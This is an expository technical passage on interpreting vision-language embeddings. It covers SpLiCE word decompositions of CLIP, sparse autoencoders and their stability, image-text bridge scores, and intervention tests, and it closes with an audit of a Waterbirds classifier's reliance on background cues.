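CLIP's text encoder can supply named vectors without any example pictures. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that rewrites an image embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings. Its vocabulary is 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in web captions. To deal with the modality gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each vocabulary embedding, then rescales the results to length 1.

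Let z be the resulting image embedding, let the columns of C be the word embeddings, and let w hold one weight per word. SpLiCE chooses the weights that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σᵢ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

The first term is the error of the sum. The second penalizes the total weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. In the main experiments, Bhalla and colleagues chose λ so that 5 to 20 words had nonzero weights.

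Suppose that "dog" is at (1, 0), "snow" at (0, 1) and "husky" at (0.8, 0.6), and that an image has the same embedding as "husky". That embedding equals "husky" at a weight of 1, or "dog" at 0.8 plus "snow" at 0.6. The total weights are 1 and 1.4, so SpLiCE returns "husky". If the vocabulary lacked that word, SpLiCE would describe the same embedding as "dog, snow". The list is the description with the lowest total weight in a given vocabulary, so a different vocabulary may give a different list. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate the lists, and suggest that a noun such as "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit".

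Weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even where a word has an antonym, CLIP doesn't place the two in opposite directions. After centring, the average cosine between a word and its antonym was 0.14, far from the −1 that opposite directions would give.

To test how much information the lists preserve, Bhalla and colleagues turned them back into embeddings, then classified the embeddings by comparing them with captions. The table gives accuracy with lists of 20 to 35 words.

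| Dataset | Original CLIP | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

The rebuilt embeddings keep most of the accuracy but are not close to the originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than when Bhalla and colleagues replaced the 15,000 words with random vectors. They attribute this to non-semantic noise in CLIP's embeddings. But information missing from a list of words need not be noise. For example, Koishigarina and colleagues could recover from CLIP's embeddings which shape had which colour, which the list "red, blue, square, circle" doesn't specify.

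The random vectors are also a useful control, because 15,000 vectors in 512 dimensions can approximate almost any embedding. A low error would therefore not show that CLIP builds its embeddings from words. The classification results are better evidence, because the words clearly outperformed random vectors there. However, that test compares the rebuilt embeddings with texts, which favours a vocabulary made of texts.

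SpLiCE assumes that CLIP's embeddings are additive, which Bhalla and colleagues tested separately. They placed two ImageNet photographs in opposite corners of a blank picture and found the weighted sum of the two photographs' embeddings closest to the embedding of the combined picture. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the real embedding. Two unrelated images have a cosine of about 0.3 in their model, so the best sum of two images would have a cosine of about 0.37 with an unrelated third, well below 0.76. But a cosine of 0.76 is still an angle of about 40 degrees, so the sum leaves much of the combined picture's embedding unexplained. The experiment also used whole objects placed side by side, so it doesn't establish that "red" and "square" add up in the same way.

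### Learning the concepts instead

A fixed vocabulary can't include a concept that has no short name. A sparse autoencoder learns its own concept vectors d₁, d₂ and so on from the embeddings. For an embedding a, it computes

c = Π(Wa + b)

and rebuilds a as Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ. Here W and b are learned, and Π sets most of the results to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. Training minimises the average of ‖a − Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ‖². The concepts have no names at first. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and guess what they share.

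Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on four image-text models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece. For each model, they used 600,000 embeddings of MS-COCO images and captions. In every model, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings better than an older method, semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, when both used the same small number of concepts. BatchTopK autoencoders did slightly better than the others. They keep the largest values across a whole batch, so a complicated picture can use more concepts than a simple one.

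Good reconstruction from few concepts doesn't confirm the displacement claim. In the irregular arrangement of blue and red circles and squares, the change from blue to red has a different direction for each shape. A sparse autoencoder with four concepts, one for each kind of image, would still rebuild all four embeddings perfectly, using a single concept for each. It would have a concept for "red square" but none for "red". The method always describes embeddings as sums, even when they have no additive structure.

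Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction error, by how few concepts it uses, or by how close to perpendicular its concept vectors are, but none of these measures guarantees that people can understand the concepts. To test this more directly, Chiaburu and colleagues gave a language model captions of image patches along with a concept's activations, and asked it to describe the concept. A language model then used the description to predict the concept's activations on other images. On DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, the accuracy of these predictions did not correlate with the usual measures, which also did not correlate with one another.

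### Dictionaries that change between runs

An autoencoder retrained from different random weights may find different concepts in the same embeddings. The autoencoder's stability is the average cosine between the concept vectors of two runs, paired to make that average as high as possible.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on SigLIP2, each with 4,096 concepts, and found an average stability of 0.16 across runs. But 512 of the concepts accounted for about 99% of all activation, and stability was 0.92 when they compared only the top 512 from each run. Common concepts such as "red" or "two women" reappeared across runs, while rare ones such as "yaks" often did not. They didn't report the same figures for CLIP. For CLIP and both versions of SigLIP, they varied the mix of images and texts used to train the autoencoder, and the most active concepts looked similar each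 time.

This is more reassuring for someone summarising a dataset than for someone looking for a hidden flaw. A particular logo or watermark is likely to be rare in general photographs, so its concept may well be among the 3,584 that share the remaining 1% of activation.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reduces the instability by restricting where concept vectors can lie. Each vector must be a weighted average of real embeddings, or close to one. In practice, the averages use 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the embeddings. On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 and hardly changed the reconstruction, with an R² of 89.3% against 89.5%. Part of the gain in stability may come from how the runs start. In the published pseudocode, the concept vectors start at the cluster centres, so runs that share centres also share a starting point.

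Stable concepts could still be the wrong ones, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether their method recovers known objects. They made collages of four objects from a set of 9 to 20 objects, and checked how well the best single concept indicated whether each object was present. For SigLIP, the average accuracy was 95.9% with the restricted autoencoder and 82.9% with a standard one. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the standard autoencoder was not far above a trivial answer.

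### Image concepts and text concepts

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that, in all four models, most concepts respond almost exclusively to images or almost exclusively to texts, even though the models match pictures with captions. A single concept for "surfboard" that responds to both would be an exception. The pattern was even clearer when they gave more weight to the most active concepts.

The modality gap probably explains some of this. Their published objective doesn't subtract an average first, so the autoencoder also has to use some concepts to reconstruct the positions of the two clouds. But many concept vectors, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, are nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate images from texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this by how a sparse autoencoder selects concepts. For example, pictures of surfboards might be at (1, 0.5) and texts about surfboards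 at (1, −0.5), so that only the second coordinate separates images from texts. The concept vector (1, 0) is perpendicular to the direction of that separation. But if the autoencoder activates the concept only when the sum of the two coordinates exceeds 1, the picture scores 1.5 and the text 0.5, so only the picture activates it.

An image concept and a text concept can still point in similar directions, which is how they contribute to a match. To find such links, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a bridge score for every pair of concepts:

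Bᵢⱼ = E[cᵢ c′ⱼ] (dᵢ·dⱼ)

where cᵢ is the activation of concept i for an image, c′ⱼ is the activation of concept j for its caption, and E is the average over matching pairs. The score is high if the two concepts are often active together and have similar vectors. Adding up Bᵢⱼ over all pairs of concepts gives the average dot product between the rebuilt embeddings of images and their captions. The bridge scores thus divide CLIP's matching score into contributions from pairs of concepts. In one example, an image concept for surfboards had strong links to a whole group of text concepts with related descriptions.

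A link can have a high bridge score without helping CLIP choose the right caption. Two very common concepts can be active together in mismatched pairs almost as often as in true ones, and InfoNCE depends on the difference between true and mismatched pairs. Recomputing the scores with shuffled captions and subtracting them from the original scores would show which links distinguish a true caption from a wrong one.

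### The smaller literature on SimCLR

There is little comparable work on SimCLR. It has no text encoder, so SpLiCE can't be applied to it directly. The main studies of sparse autoencoders on image embeddings use CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 or networks trained on labels, but a sparse autoencoder could in principle be trained on SimCLR's h.

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) evaluates many self-supervised models, including SimCLR. It divides each model's embeddings into clusters and trains a linear model to predict an image's cluster from labels for its objects, setting, materials and textures. If the labels predict the clusters well, the model groups images in ways that people can describe. This "reverse" probe relies on distance rather than displacement, so it can detect a tight cluster of red apples even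 if no direction stands for "red". All the models had describable clusters, some based on objects and others on scenery, materials or textures. The models ranked similarly, but not identically, under ordinary probes.

Another option is to change the training so that single coordinates can have a meaning. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires every coordinate to be zero or positive. Most rotations would make some coordinates negative, so this removes much of the freedom to rotate that SimCLR's loss allows. Fewer than 10% of the resulting coordinates are active for any one image, and the coordinates line up better with groups of similar images. This makes the embeddings easier to read, but the result applies to a modified model, not to SimCLR as published.

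### Readable and used

For a linear classifier, one can state exactly how a readable concept differs from one that the classifier uses. Suppose a sparse autoencoder writes an embedding as Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + r, where r is the part it fails to rebuild. Apart from a constant, the classifier's score is

w·a = Σᵢ cᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·r

Concept i is readable if cᵢ is clearly above zero when the concept is present. It affects the score only if w·dᵢ also differs from zero. For example, a logo with cᵢ = 0.3 adds 0.6 to the "truck" score if w·dᵢ = 2, and nothing if w is perpendicular to dᵢ. The remainder r also matters because it may contain traces of the logo that the list of concepts misses.

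The simplest intervention is to set cᵢ to zero and measure accuracy again. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on celebrity photographs by removing the words "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's lists.

| Classifier | Gender, before | Gender, after | Glasses, before | Glasses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with captions | 97% | 96% | 88% | 69% |
| Linear probe | 89% | 85% | 88% | 59% |

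Accuracy on glasses fell much more than accuracy on gender, so the words carry most of the information these classifiers use to detect glasses. Some information seems to remain when the classifier compares images with captions, perhaps in related words. Removing a few unrelated words of similar weight would have been a useful control.

Adding or removing one direction is safer than replacing the whole embedding. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that replacing CLIP's embeddings with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions usually lowers the accuracy of caption-based classification, because the new embeddings include the reconstruction error. Keeping the original embedding and adding a direction built from its sparse concepts improved accuracy on all three datasets and both versions of CLIP tested. In the closest equivalent for retrieval, Trager and colleagues subtracted the embedding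 of shirts in general, which made it much easier to find one particular shirt.

Researchers can also test a concept by editing an image and checking whether the concept's activity changes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They found up to three concepts whose activity best matched each human label, such as "spotted breast" in photographs of birds. They then used an image generator to add spots to a plain-breasted bird without changing anything else, and checked whether the matched concepts became active.

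Concepts that matched the labels well did not always respond to the edit. With one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's embeddings of birds, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A concept can match "spotted breast" because it responds to a species or a habitat that tends to go with spots. Klotz and colleagues also ran an untrained autoencoder as a control, and its response to edits was close to zero, as expected. But on a popular measure of whether each concept responds to one kind of thing, the trained and untrained autoencoders got almost the same score.

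Editing pictures in this way tests whether a concept changes with the property it is named after. Testing whether a classifier uses the concept requires changing the concept itself and measuring the classifier's output.

Interventions on larger systems that contain CLIP don't establish what happens in CLIP's own embeddings. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next, which passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, and intervened on activations inside the language model. Adding the difference between the average activations for two image classes moved the system's description of a picture towards the second class. For example, shifting the activations for a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" led the system to describe a picnic scene. Directions taken from the words for the same classes worked no better than random ones.

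Rajaram and colleagues also found image information that is readable but apparently not used. Linear probes could identify the object in a picture from the image activations throughout the language model, yet setting those activations to zero after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were. They conclude that the system has already moved the image information elsewhere by then. Coherence is a loose measure, since a fluent description can be wrong, but the finding is a reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that the model uses the information.

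### An audit of a bird classifier

The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, most landbirds are on land and most waterbirds are on water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Suppose an auditor has a linear classifier trained on CLIP embeddings of these pictures and doesn't know about this correlation.

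The auditor can start by using SpLiCE to express each picture's CLIP embedding as a weighted combination of words, then averaging the weights for each kind of bird. When Bhalla and colleagues did this, "bamboo" had the highest average weight for landbirds in the training set.

| Average weight of "bamboo" | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

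In the training set, "bamboo" has 28 times as much weight for landbirds as for waterbirds. In the other two sets, the weights are nearly equal, so the difference comes from how the training pictures were assembled, not from landbirds themselves. The auditor didn't need background labels to find this. A cue without a name in the vocabulary, such as a camera artefact, would have been much harder to find.

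So far the auditor knows that the training data contain a misleading cue and that CLIP's embeddings encode it, but a classifier could still use the shape of the beak instead. Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear probe that correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. When they set the probe's weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest" to zero, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell by only one point, to 97%.

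The increase suggests that the probe used these words, but lowering the threshold for "waterbird" might have produced the same two figures. Removing words for land makes the probe more likely to answer "waterbird" for any picture with a land background. Testing the probe on pictures of landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations. A lower threshold would cause more mistakes on these pictures, whereas removing words for land should hardly affect them, because those words have little weight in pictures of water. The auditor should also remove unrelated words of similar total weight, to check that the improvement depends on which words are removed.

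After the change, the probe still misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land. Other words for land may remain in the lists, and the probe may also treat the absence of words for water as evidence of a landbird. A probe on SpLiCE's word weights is also a different classifier from one on the original embeddings, so the result may not hold for the classifier under audit.

The auditor can test that classifier directly by changing the pictures, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo. The auditor pastes the same waterbird onto a bamboo forest and onto a lake, then runs the original classifier on both pictures. If the labels often differ, the classifier depends on the background. This conclusion requires no assumption about directions or dictionaries. Moving the bird from one lake to another shows how often the label changes merely because the picture was edited.
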